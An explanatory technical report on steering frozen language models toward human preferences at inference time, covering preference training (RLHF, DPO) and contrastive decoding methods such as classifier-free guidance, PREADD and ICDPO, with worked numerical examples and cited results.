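# Steering language models toward human preferences at inference time, without fine-tuning

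## How language models generate text and how preferences are usually trained into them

Steering at inference time changes what a language model writes while it generates text, without altering the model itself. The usual way to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on data that record human preferences. One group of steering methods requires no training. These methods run the same model twice on the same request, once with preferred examples or instructions in the input and once with dispreferred ones, and use the difference between the two sets of predictions to shift the wording of the reply. Researchers have tested them mostly on open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, while the largest models have trillions.

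### From scores to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation. Inference comes later, when people prompt the trained model and it generates text.

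For every token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits u into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i | context) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

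Steering methods mostly work with the logarithms of such probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by every token at that position, so the gap between two tokens is the same on both scales. "All" leads "the" by 0.3 in both logits and log-probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding a number to only one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against each other token by the exponential of the number. Adding 0.5 to the logit of "the" raises its odds against "all" from 0.74 to 1.22, making it the more likely of the two.

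The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. In the same example, the probability of "the" after "all" is 0.77, so the pair "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

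Decoding is the step that picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Odd tokens are individually improbable, but the vocabulary contains so many that sampling picks one often enough to produce strange sentences. A common remedy is temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02. The decoder then appends the chosen token to the context, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position.

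### Conditioning and in-context learning

Every prediction depends on the context (this is called conditioning), so changing the context changes the predictions. After the text "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is added to the context, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. Instructions work the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt, a text placed before the user's message, that asks for answers in the style of a pirate. The system prompt shifts the probabilities of the tokens in the reply, even though the user's question is unchanged.

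Examples in a prompt can replace instructions. If a prompt contains two multiple-choice questions in computer science, each followed by the letter of its answer, and then a third without an answer, the likely continuation is a single letter. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, because performance on the task improves while the weights stay the same, and only the context and the activity inside the network differ. According to them, demonstrations seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the output. Even demonstrations with wrong answers can improve results, and returns diminish after a small number of examples. Examples of a preference should therefore convey a manner of answering easily, but it is less certain that they also convey the judgement behind it.

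### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A model that has only learned to continue web text often makes a poor assistant. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through instruction and preference training, answered in two sentences.

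Much of what makes a reply good is easier to recognise in a comparison than to write down as a rule. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The standard unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "win") and a dispreferred response y_l (l for "lose"). In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the prompt asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response points out that embezzlement is a felony and declines to help, while the dispreferred one suggests starting with fake expense reports.

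Public collections of such pairs are large. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 conversations in which an AI assistant gave two replies and a human annotator marked the better one. For UltraFeedback, another widely used set, GPT-4 made the judgements, so the "human preference" in an experiment may be a language model's estimate of what people prefer.

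To turn comparisons into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 0.5. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2 with probability 0.88. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt. The formula also cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as when most raters prefer A to B,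 B to C and C to A. Lambert treats this preference model as an approximation that often works well in practice.

Developers use the formula to train a reward model. They take a language model, replace its token output layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). This loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected response's.

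### The objective behind preference training

It might seem that the next step is to train the language model to earn the highest possible reward. In practice this goes wrong, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was trained on. The usual objective therefore rewards high scores and charges for departures from a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it stood before preference training:

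maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here π is a policy, a model treated as a probability distribution over responses, and E is the average over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when π and π_ref are identical and positive otherwise. The number β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and keeps responses varied, whereas a model trained without it could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

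This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), or π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The probability that π* gives each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. With π* defined this way, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

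Suppose the reference model gives a dull answer a probability of 0.9 and a good one 0.1, and the good one earns 2 more units of reward. With β = 1, the good answer's probability rises to 0.45 at the optimum. It rises to 0.86 with β = 0.5, but only to 0.23 with β = 2. The optimum reweights answers the reference model could already produce, so if the good answer had started with a probability of zero, no reward could have raised it.

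Nobody can compute π* directly for ordinary text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of ten tokens. Every practical method therefore avoids computing that sum. Fine-tuning changes the weights until the model approximates π*, while steering keeps the weights fixed and tries to shift the reference model's predictions toward π* as it generates text.

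### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) approaches this optimum in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good responses to instructions. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, subject to the KL penalty. The algorithm is traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO). OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022. By Lambert's count, it used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. The procedure is expensive and complex, and because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, optimising too much against it makes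 the results worse.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that the reward is β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When they put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, the prompt term, which contains the intractable Z(x), cancelled. What remained was a loss that a developer can minimise directly on preference pairs by adjusting the weights of the model π_θ:

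−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to dispreferred ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. The log-ratio in the loss is an implicit reward, a score computed from two language-model probabilities. The theory behind steering by contrast uses the same idea.

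Preference training is now one of several training stages. Jurafsky and Martin place it third of four, after instruction tuning and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### What "without fine-tuning" can mean

Authors use "training-free", "inference-time" and "without fine-tuning" loosely. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies "training-free" to methods that differ a good deal in what must be trained beforehand.

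URIAL, one of the methods in the survey, involves no training and only places a system prompt and three worked examples before the user's request. Pan and colleagues say its results are comparable to fine-tuning, and they trace the idea to the claim that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining while alignment mostly selects a format for answers. Lambert rejects that claim as a general account. Base models can learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. Lambert thinks the view that post-training draws out what a model already has fits light recipes but not the compute-heavy ones behind the leading models. If so, methods without training are most likely to work for preferences about things like tone, format and caution, where the frozen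 model can already produce the better answer.

The term "inference-time alignment" is also used more loosely, for methods that keep the generator frozen but train a separate model to steer it. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, define it as keeping the reference model fixed and using a reward model only at test time, either to guide the choice of tokens or to pick the best of several finished responses, as in best-of-N sampling. Somebody still has to collect preference pairs and train the reward model on them. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) use the term even more loosely. They put "inference time alignment" in the subtitle of *Would I Lie To You?*, but they fine-tuned their 551-million-parameter model with a variant of DPO while training a scoring layer on top of it. Only the use of those scores to choose among candidate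 responses happens at inference.

Other methods rely on earlier tuning. Nudging, also covered in the survey by Pan and colleagues, combines a large base model, which stays unchanged, with a much smaller model that has already been aligned through ordinary preference training.

This report focuses on steering by the contrast between two conditioned runs of one model, which belongs to the strict sense. Trained helpers also leave the generator unchanged, so comparing the two approaches can help show what a learned reward adds. Borrowed tuning is closer in form because it also combines the predictions of two language models, but part of its signal comes from earlier training rather than the prompt. Even in the strict sense, "frozen" means only that the method itself doesn't change the model's weights. Many of the open models that researchers steer are chat models that developers had already fine-tuned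 on instructions and preferences, so any gain measured on them comes on top of that training.

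## Subtracting one conditioned prediction from another

At every position in the reply, steering by contrast gets two sets of next-token probabilities from the same frozen model. The input with preferred examples or instructions gives the positive branch, p₊, and the input with dispreferred ones gives the negative branch, p₋. The contrast of a token is the difference between their logarithms:

contrast = log p₊(token) − log p₋(token)

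A contrast of zero means the token is equally likely in both branches, and a contrast of 0.69 means it is twice as likely in the positive one. Much of what determines the next word, such as grammar and the subject of the question, is the same in both inputs and largely cancels. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) shows what remains by ranking a model's vocabulary by the contrast between the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and no prompt. Tokens such as "dragons" and "Cathedral" ranked near the top at various points in the text, while "Queensland" and "1913" ranked near the bottom.

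### One decoding step

To produce one token of the reply, the decoder does the following:

1. It runs the model on the positive input and on the negative input, each followed by the reply so far. These two forward passes give p₊ and p₋.
2. It finds the most likely token in the positive branch and discards every token whose p₊ is below a fraction α of that token's. This fraction is the plausibility threshold, and a common value is 0.1.
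3. It gives each remaining token the score log p₊ − γ · log p₋. The number γ is the steering weight.
4. It applies the softmax to the scores, so that the probabilities of the remaining tokens add up to one. Discarded tokens have probability zero.
5. It samples a token from these probabilities, or takes the most probable one.
6. It appends that token to both inputs and starts again.

Here is the calculation for a vocabulary of four tokens, with percentages rounded:

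| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive branch p₊ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Negative branch p₋ | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.2498 | 0.0002 |
| Contrast | −0.18 | 0.69 | −0.27 | 3.91 |
| Result with γ = 1, no threshold | 2% | 4% | 1% | 93% |
| Result with γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 23% | 56% | 21% | 0% |
| Result with γ = 0.5, α = 0.1 | 36% | 43% | 21% | 0% |

With γ = 1, the softmax of the scores is the ratio p₊/p₋, rescaled to add up to one. The ratios are 0.83 for A, 2 for B, 0.76 for C and 50 for D, so D has about 93% of the probability even though it had only 1% in the positive branch. A threshold of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 and removes D. B then leads with about 56%, although A was the most likely token in both branches. Halving γ leaves B ahead with about 43%.

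### What the plausibility threshold does

Without a threshold, D scores highest because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Contrastive Decoding* when they subtracted a small model's predictions from a large model's, and they introduced the threshold to solve it. In one example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, so its contrast was above 10, far higher than that of the correct continuation, "1961".

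The raw contrast also makes the opposite error, scoring a correct token too low. The tokeniser split "unicorn" into two pieces, and after the first piece both models gave the second a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast was almost zero, lower than that of many wrong continuations. The threshold handles this case too, because when one token has a probability of 0.99, no other token can pass the cutoff. With α = 0.1, this happens whenever the positive branch gives one token more than about 91%, and the contrast then has no effect. When the positive branch spreads its probability more widely, more tokens can pass, and the contrast decides among them.

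When Li and colleagues removed this filter from their method with GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text.

However, the threshold can also improve answers by itself, which makes some reported gains hard to interpret. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. When asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, the model assigned a probability of 91.2% to "No", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "Yes", so ordinary sampling would be wrong about one time in eleven. A threshold of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 9.12%, which removes "Yes" and makes the answer right every time, without any contrast.

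*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in captions written by three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With ordinary sampling, 31.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. The threshold alone lowered this to 23.5%, but combining it with a contrast against a noisy copy of the picture lowered it only to 28.8%. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, one contrast method had a slightly lower rate than the threshold alone, 51.8% against 53.4%. Greedy decoding beat every contrast method on all three models.

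These experiments show that a gain over ordinary sampling is weak evidence for contrast unless the experiment also includes greedy decoding and the threshold alone. They concern errors about images, so they do not show that contrast fails for preferences expressed in text. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the threshold alone on grade-school mathematics problems. It helped when the model sampled a single answer, but not when it took the majority vote of several. With the contrast included, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model improved from 68% to 74% on a vote of twenty, so the subtraction itself contributed something.

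### Why the two histories must match

In the last step, the decoder appends the same token to both inputs, even if the negative branch alone would have chosen a different one. Otherwise the two texts would soon diverge, and *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting one branch's predictions from the other's would then be meaningless.

Suppose a user writes about losing a job. If the model generated a separate reply for each input, it might begin "I'm sorry to" under the positive input and "You should have" under the negative one. The token "hear" is very likely after the first opening and almost impossible after the second, so its contrast would be very large, but only because of grammar. If both branches instead continue from "I'm sorry to", both make "hear" likely and its contrast is close to zero. The preference had its effect earlier, when the decoder chose "I'm"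 over "You".

Matching histories also give the contrast a meaning for a whole reply, because the token contrasts then add up to

log p₊(y | x) − log p₋(y | x)

where x is the request and y is the reply. This number compares how likely the same reply is under the two conditions. The negative branch never writes a bad answer of its own. It only supplies probabilities for the text that the two branches share.

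Choosing one token at a time is not the same as choosing among whole replies by their total score. At each position, the softmax divides by a sum that depends on the text so far, so a promising first token can lead to a position where every continuation is poor. Li and colleagues note that optimising the score of the whole sequence is intractable, so they score individual tokens.

### Two formulas and how they relate

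The subtraction form, log p₊ − γ · log p₋, needs only the two branches. The other common form starts from the base distribution, p₀, which is the model's prediction with neither kind of added material, and adds a multiple of the contrast:

log p₀ + w · (log p₊ − log p₋)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies p₀ by (p₊/p₋)ʷ and rescales the result. The steering weight is now w, and w = 0 gives back the unsteered model. Computing all three distributions takes three forward passes per token.

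The two forms behave differently where the branches agree. If p₊ and p₋ are identical at some position, the contrast is zero for every token, and the base-plus-contrast form leaves p₀ unchanged. The subtraction form gives (1 − γ) · log p₊. With γ = 0.5, this is the same as sampling from the positive branch at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. With γ = 1, every token that passes the threshold gets the same score, and the decoder chooses among them at random.

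Many methods save the third pass by using the positive branch as the base. If p₀ is replaced by p₊ and the weight is written as β, the formula becomes

(1 + β) · log p₊ − β · log p₋

This β is a steering weight, unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty in preference training. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses this formula as its general definition of contrastive decoding. The survey writes it with logits instead of log-probabilities, which gives the same result.

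The formula looks different from the subtraction form, but taking out the factor 1 + β shows how close they are:

(1 + β) · log p₊ − β · log p₋ = (1 + β) · [log p₊ − (β / (1 + β)) · log p₋]

The expression in square brackets is the subtraction form with γ = β/(1 + β). Any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 corresponds to β = γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front scales every score equally, as a temperature of 1/(1 + β), or 1 − γ, would. The two forms therefore rank the tokens identically and give the same text under greedy decoding. When sampling, they differ only in temperature.

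In the four-token example, γ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. With the threshold in place, the (1 + β) form gives B a probability of about 52%, compared with 43% under the subtraction form. Sampling from the (1 + β) form at a temperature of 2 lowers this to 43%.

At γ = 1, the formula for β divides by zero. As γ approaches 1, β grows without limit and the (1 + β) form puts all its probability on the token with the largest ratio p₊/p₋. O'Brien and Lewis left out the case of equal weights because it gave worse results than a smaller weight on the negative side. Above γ = 1, no positive β gives an equivalent form, and where the two branches agree, the subtraction form favours the less likely of the surviving tokens.

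O'Brien and Lewis prefer the (1 + β) form because it lets β set how much the contrast counts, separately from the sampling temperature, which sets how varied the text is. The form also makes the effect on any two tokens easy to calculate, as *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for models that take images. Compared with the positive branch alone, the log-odds of one token against another change by β times the difference between their contrasts. In the example, A and C both have negative contrasts, but A's is less negative, so with β = 1 the odds of A against C rise from 2.6 to 2.9. By the same rule, a good token with a positive contrast becomes less likely relative to a bad token with a larger contrast.

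### A neutral prompt as the negative branch

The negative input can leave out the material that the positive input adds, and need not contain anything dispreferred. In that case, p₋ is the base distribution, and the contrast measures how the added material changes the prediction. Classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez and colleagues adapted from image generation to text, works this way.

Their derivation starts from a classifier that estimates how probable it is that a text w came from a prompt c. To make the text follow the prompt more closely, they multiply the model's ordinary probability p(w) by the classifier's estimate p(c|w), raised to a power s. Bayes' rule states that p(c|w) is proportional to p(w|c)/p(w), so the language model can do the classifier's work:

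p(w) · p(c|w)ˢ ∝ p(w|c)ˢ / p(w)ˢ⁻¹

Taking logarithms gives s · log p₊ − (s − 1) · log p₋, which is the (1 + β) form with β = s − 1. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 it has its ordinary effect, and above 1 its effect is exaggerated. (The paper's symbol for s is γ, but this is not the γ of the subtraction form.) A language model can predict text from whatever context it has, so it doesn't need the special training that image generators need before they can run without a prompt. With s = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%.

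Adding a plausibility threshold means the method no longer follows from Bayes' rule, which gives no reason to discard a token. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) acknowledges this but adds the threshold because it works well in practice. If the prompted model gives a token a very low probability, sampling it is a bad idea even when the implied classifier rates it highly.

*Context Steering* (CoS; He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses the same subtraction for personalisation. It runs a model with (p₊) and without (p₋) a statement about the user and combines the results as (1 + λ) · log p₊ − λ · log p₋, so λ is the same as β. At λ = 0 this is ordinary prompting, and at λ = −1 the model answers as if it had never seen the statement. When Llama-2-7B-chat explained Newton's second law to a user who wrote "I am a toddler", λ = −1 produced a conventional explanation with F = ma,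 while λ = 3 produced an explanation with giggles, capital letters and a game of chasing a toy. Fifteen participants rated film descriptions tailored to a user's favourite genre as more personalised as λ increased, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

A neutral negative branch is easy to write, but the contrast then includes everything the added material implies. He et al. encountered this problem when they used the method in reverse, to estimate how strongly a given context had shaped a finished text. The statement "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes simple explanations more likely, but because it mentions STEM, it also makes anything to do with science more likely. Contrasting it with "I am of high STEM proficiency" cancels the shared subject and leaves the difference in proficiency.

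Sanchez and colleagues used similarly matched inputs in their chatbot experiment. The negative input was the default system prompt of GPT4All-J, a chat model of about 6 billion parameters, and the positive input was the same prompt with one detail changed, such as a request for a sad response. At s = 3, people judged that the steered reply followed the changed prompt better than an ordinary reply did in 75% of comparisons. The steered replies were no less relevant to the user's question.

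### From two models to two prompts

The earliest of these methods for language models used separately trained models in place of prompts. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. It then steered an unmodified GPT-2 Large with the base-plus-contrast formula, using the non-toxic copy as the positive side, the toxic copy as the negative side and a weight of 2. When 25 continuations were sampled for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to about 13%.

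Liu and colleagues also tried subtracting the toxic model from the base model without adding a non-toxic one. That lowered the figure to 19%, but the text was less fluent and less varied. They attributed the loss of fluency and variety to a less effective contrast. The toxic model had learned the style of online comments along with their toxicity, and only a second model trained on comments could cancel the style.

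Li and colleagues' contrastive decoding removed the need for extra training. It subtracted the log-probabilities of OPT-125M from those of OPT-13B, a model from the same family with about a hundred times as many parameters. Both models tend to repeat themselves and drift off topic, but the smaller one does so more, so the subtraction suppresses those faults. The method aimed to improve prose in general rather than to match a particular preference. Li and colleagues also pointed out that one model could produce both predictions if it were given less of the context for the one being subtracted. This special case matches an objective that researchers had used in 2016 to make dialogue systems less bland.

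Using one model under two prompts avoids the need for a second model with a matching vocabulary, and the preference can be changed by rewriting a prompt. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) applied this method to toxicity with OPT-6.7B. The positive prediction was the model's ordinary one, and the negative prediction came from adding a sentence before the prompt describing the text as threatening, sexually explicit or profane. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in the dataset, the average toxicity score of the continuations fell from 0.375 to 0.299. Human raters judged 44% of the steered continuations toxic, compared with 56% of the ordinary ones.

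Pei and colleagues also tried simply instructing OPT-6.7B not to write toxic text, which raised the toxicity score to 0.441. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, and mentioning toxicity apparently made toxic text more likely. Subtraction makes use of this effect, because the negative branch only needs a prompt that makes the unwanted text more likely.

The weights in these papers are hard to compare, since each uses its own symbol and formula. Converted to the two scales used here, some of their settings are as follows:

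| Source | Negative branch | Weight in the paper | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, without the non-toxic model | Model trained on toxic comments | α = 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues, OPT models | Smaller model | Equal weights | No finite value | 1 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | Smaller model | β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Pei and colleagues, toxicity | Same model, toxic prefix | α = −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
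| Sanchez and colleagues, LAMBADA | Same model, no prompt | γ = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Sanchez and colleagues, chatbot | Same model, default system prompt | γ = 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| He and colleagues, strongest toddler example | Same model, no user context | λ = 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

A second prompt is not always as useful as a second model. O'Brien and Lewis compared the two on the mathematics problems, using the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the positive side. With greedy decoding alone, it solved 51% of the problems. Contrasting it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised this to 56.8%, but contrasting it with itself, prompted with wrong worked solutions, raised it only to 52%. There was little to subtract because the wrong solutions had not made the model much worse. It still solved 41.3% of the problems when those solutions were its only examples.

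## Using preferred and dispreferred examples

A method can steer a frozen model with examples of preferred and dispreferred replies by placing them in the prompt, having a stronger model summarise them as written instructions, or averaging the frozen model's internal activations over them. The prompt keeps the examples word for word, while summarising reduces them to a description of how the preferred replies differ, and averaging reduces them to a list of numbers.

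### Good demonstrations and a contrastive score

In-context direct preference optimisation (ICDPO) shows the model good examples and then uses a contrast to choose among several finished replies. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, tested it on base models, which have had no instruction or preference training. The procedure is as follows:

1. Retrieve two demonstrations from a dataset, each consisting of a request and a good reply.
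2. Place them before the user's request and sample three replies.
3. Compute the probability of each reply twice, once with the demonstrations in the prompt and once without.
4. Return the reply with the highest score S.

The score is

S(d, x, y) = log π(y | d, x) − log π(y | x)

where π is the frozen model, d the demonstrations, x the request and y the reply. The positive branch contains the demonstrations, and the negative branch is the base distribution. Suppose one reply has a log-probability of −40 with the demonstrations and −46 without them, while another has −30 and −31. The second reply is far more likely in both conditions, but the first wins by 6 to 1 because the demonstrations raised its probability more. Song and colleagues derive the score from the relation between rewards and policies behind DPO, with the prompted model in the place of the fine-tuned one.

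Unlike the token-by-token methods, ICDPO only ranks replies that the prompted model has already produced and never changes their wording. The paper defines π(y | x) as the sum of the token probabilities, although the usual definition is their product. Taken literally, the paper's definition makes S the logarithm of a ratio of average token probabilities, which is similar but not equal to the sum of token contrasts.

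An extended score puts rejected examples in the negative branch:

Ŝ(d⁺, d⁻, x, y) = log π(y | d⁺, x) − log π(y | d⁻, x)

Here d⁺ contains replies that people chose, and d⁻ contains replies that they rejected. As with other matched inputs, features shared by both sets of demonstrations, such as dialogue format, should largely cancel.

ICDPO can pick the demonstrations at random or retrieve ones that resemble the user's request. For retrieval, BM25, a keyword-matching formula, first compares only the ends of the texts and keeps the 20 closest candidates. Sentence-BERT, a small model that represents the meaning of a text as a vector, then re-ranks those 20. Song and colleagues prioritize the ends because a language model continues from the end of its input, and comparing short passages also saves computation.

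The table shows results on HH-RLHF for three models of about 7 billion parameters. A separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model graded the replies. For comparison, the dataset's own replies score −11.7 on average, and those of Llama-2-7B-chat, a fine-tuned chat model, score 83.6.

| | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | −36.5 | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| *Demonstrations from the dataset* | | | |
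| Best of three by S | −20.0 | −16.1 | −12.4 |
| Best of three by Ŝ | −15.9 | −10.5 | −5.0 |
| Best of three by Ŝ, with retrieval | −16.6 | −15.9 | −9.8 |
| *Demonstrations written by Llama-2-7B-chat* | | | |
| One reply, no scoring | 18.9 | 55.2 | 63.8 |
| Best of three by S | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| Best of three by Ŝ | 28.5 | 63.7 | 71.2 |
| Best of three by Ŝ, with retrieval | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |

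Most of the improvement comes from the demonstrations rather than the contrast. Demonstrations written by Llama-2-7B-chat raise Llama-2-7B's score by 86 points on their own. Choosing among three replies by S adds 7, switching to Ŝ adds 1 and retrieval adds 6. The quality of the demonstrations matters a great deal, since the dataset's own replies raise Llama-2-7B by only 15 points with S and make Mistral-7B slightly worse. Llama-2-7B-chat had already gone through preference training, so the large gains depend on earlier fine-tuning, whose effects reach the frozen model through the text of the examples.

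Retrieval helped when the chat model had written the demonstrations and hurt when they came from the dataset. Song and colleagues attribute this to similar examples having a stronger influence. If the chosen replies are not clearly good, or the rejected ones not clearly bad, retrieval strengthens an unclear signal.

The results also differed by type of request. With randomly chosen demonstrations from the dataset and the score S, Llama-2-7B rose from 6.3 to 39.8 on harmlessness but fell from −67.7 to −71.9 on helpfulness. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness may require only a change of style, while a helpful answer needs substance that must come from the model or the examples.

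To test how well the score ranks replies, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 rank three candidates for each of 200 requests and compared its rankings with those of several scorers. They measured agreement by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when two rankings always agree on the best reply and averages about 0.61 when a scorer chooses at random among three. The reward model agreed best with GPT-4 in most cases, followed by Llama-2-7B-chat used as a scorer. S also did well, and Ŝ usually matched or beat it, coming close to the chat model. The probability under the demonstrations alone, without the contrast, did much worse. This is likely because a reply's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, and dividing by a second probability removes much of that dependence. The contrast therefore makes the frozen model usable as a judge, although it contributes less to the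 final text than the demonstrations do.

### Both kinds of example in one prompt

A prompt can also include both good and bad examples. In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) show the model a question with two answers, one labelled as preferred and the other as less preferred, and then ask for a preferred answer to a new question. In a fuller version, the model first analyses how the two answers differ. The method does not subtract token probabilities, so it works even when users cannot see them. Gao and Das tested it on GPT-3, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4.

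The examples came from a cooking forum on StackExchange and from a Reddit forum for questions of any kind. The answer with the most votes served as the positive example and the one with the fewest as the negative. GPT-4 graded the results, and its grades correlated with human ratings at 0.65 on StackExchange and 0.58 on Reddit.

| Average GPT-4 grade | ChatGPT, cooking | ChatGPT, Reddit | GPT-4, cooking | GPT-4, Reddit |
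|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.550 | 0.531 | 0.575 | 0.580 |
| Two good examples | 0.570 | 0.583 | 0.582 | 0.590 |
| One good and one bad example | 0.592 | 0.654 | 0.595 | 0.660 |
| The same pair, with analysis | 0.601 | 0.690 | 0.610 | 0.665 |

A labelled pair takes up about as much of the prompt as two good examples, so the second and third rows are the fairest test of what a bad example adds. Including the bad example improved the grade in all four cases. The last row combines two changes, a bad example and a request for an analysis, since the prompts with only good examples did not ask for one.

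Gao and Das also replaced the low-rated human answers with answers the model had generated without any examples. These worked about as well, and slightly better on Reddit, where, with analysis, ChatGPT's grade was 0.701 with generated negatives and 0.690 with human ones. Gao and Das point out that people may vote an answer down because it is rude or advertises something, which a chat model rarely does. The model's own unguided answer shows habits it does have, such as fluent but impersonal writing with few details. Developers who use generated negatives also don't need to collect bad examples.

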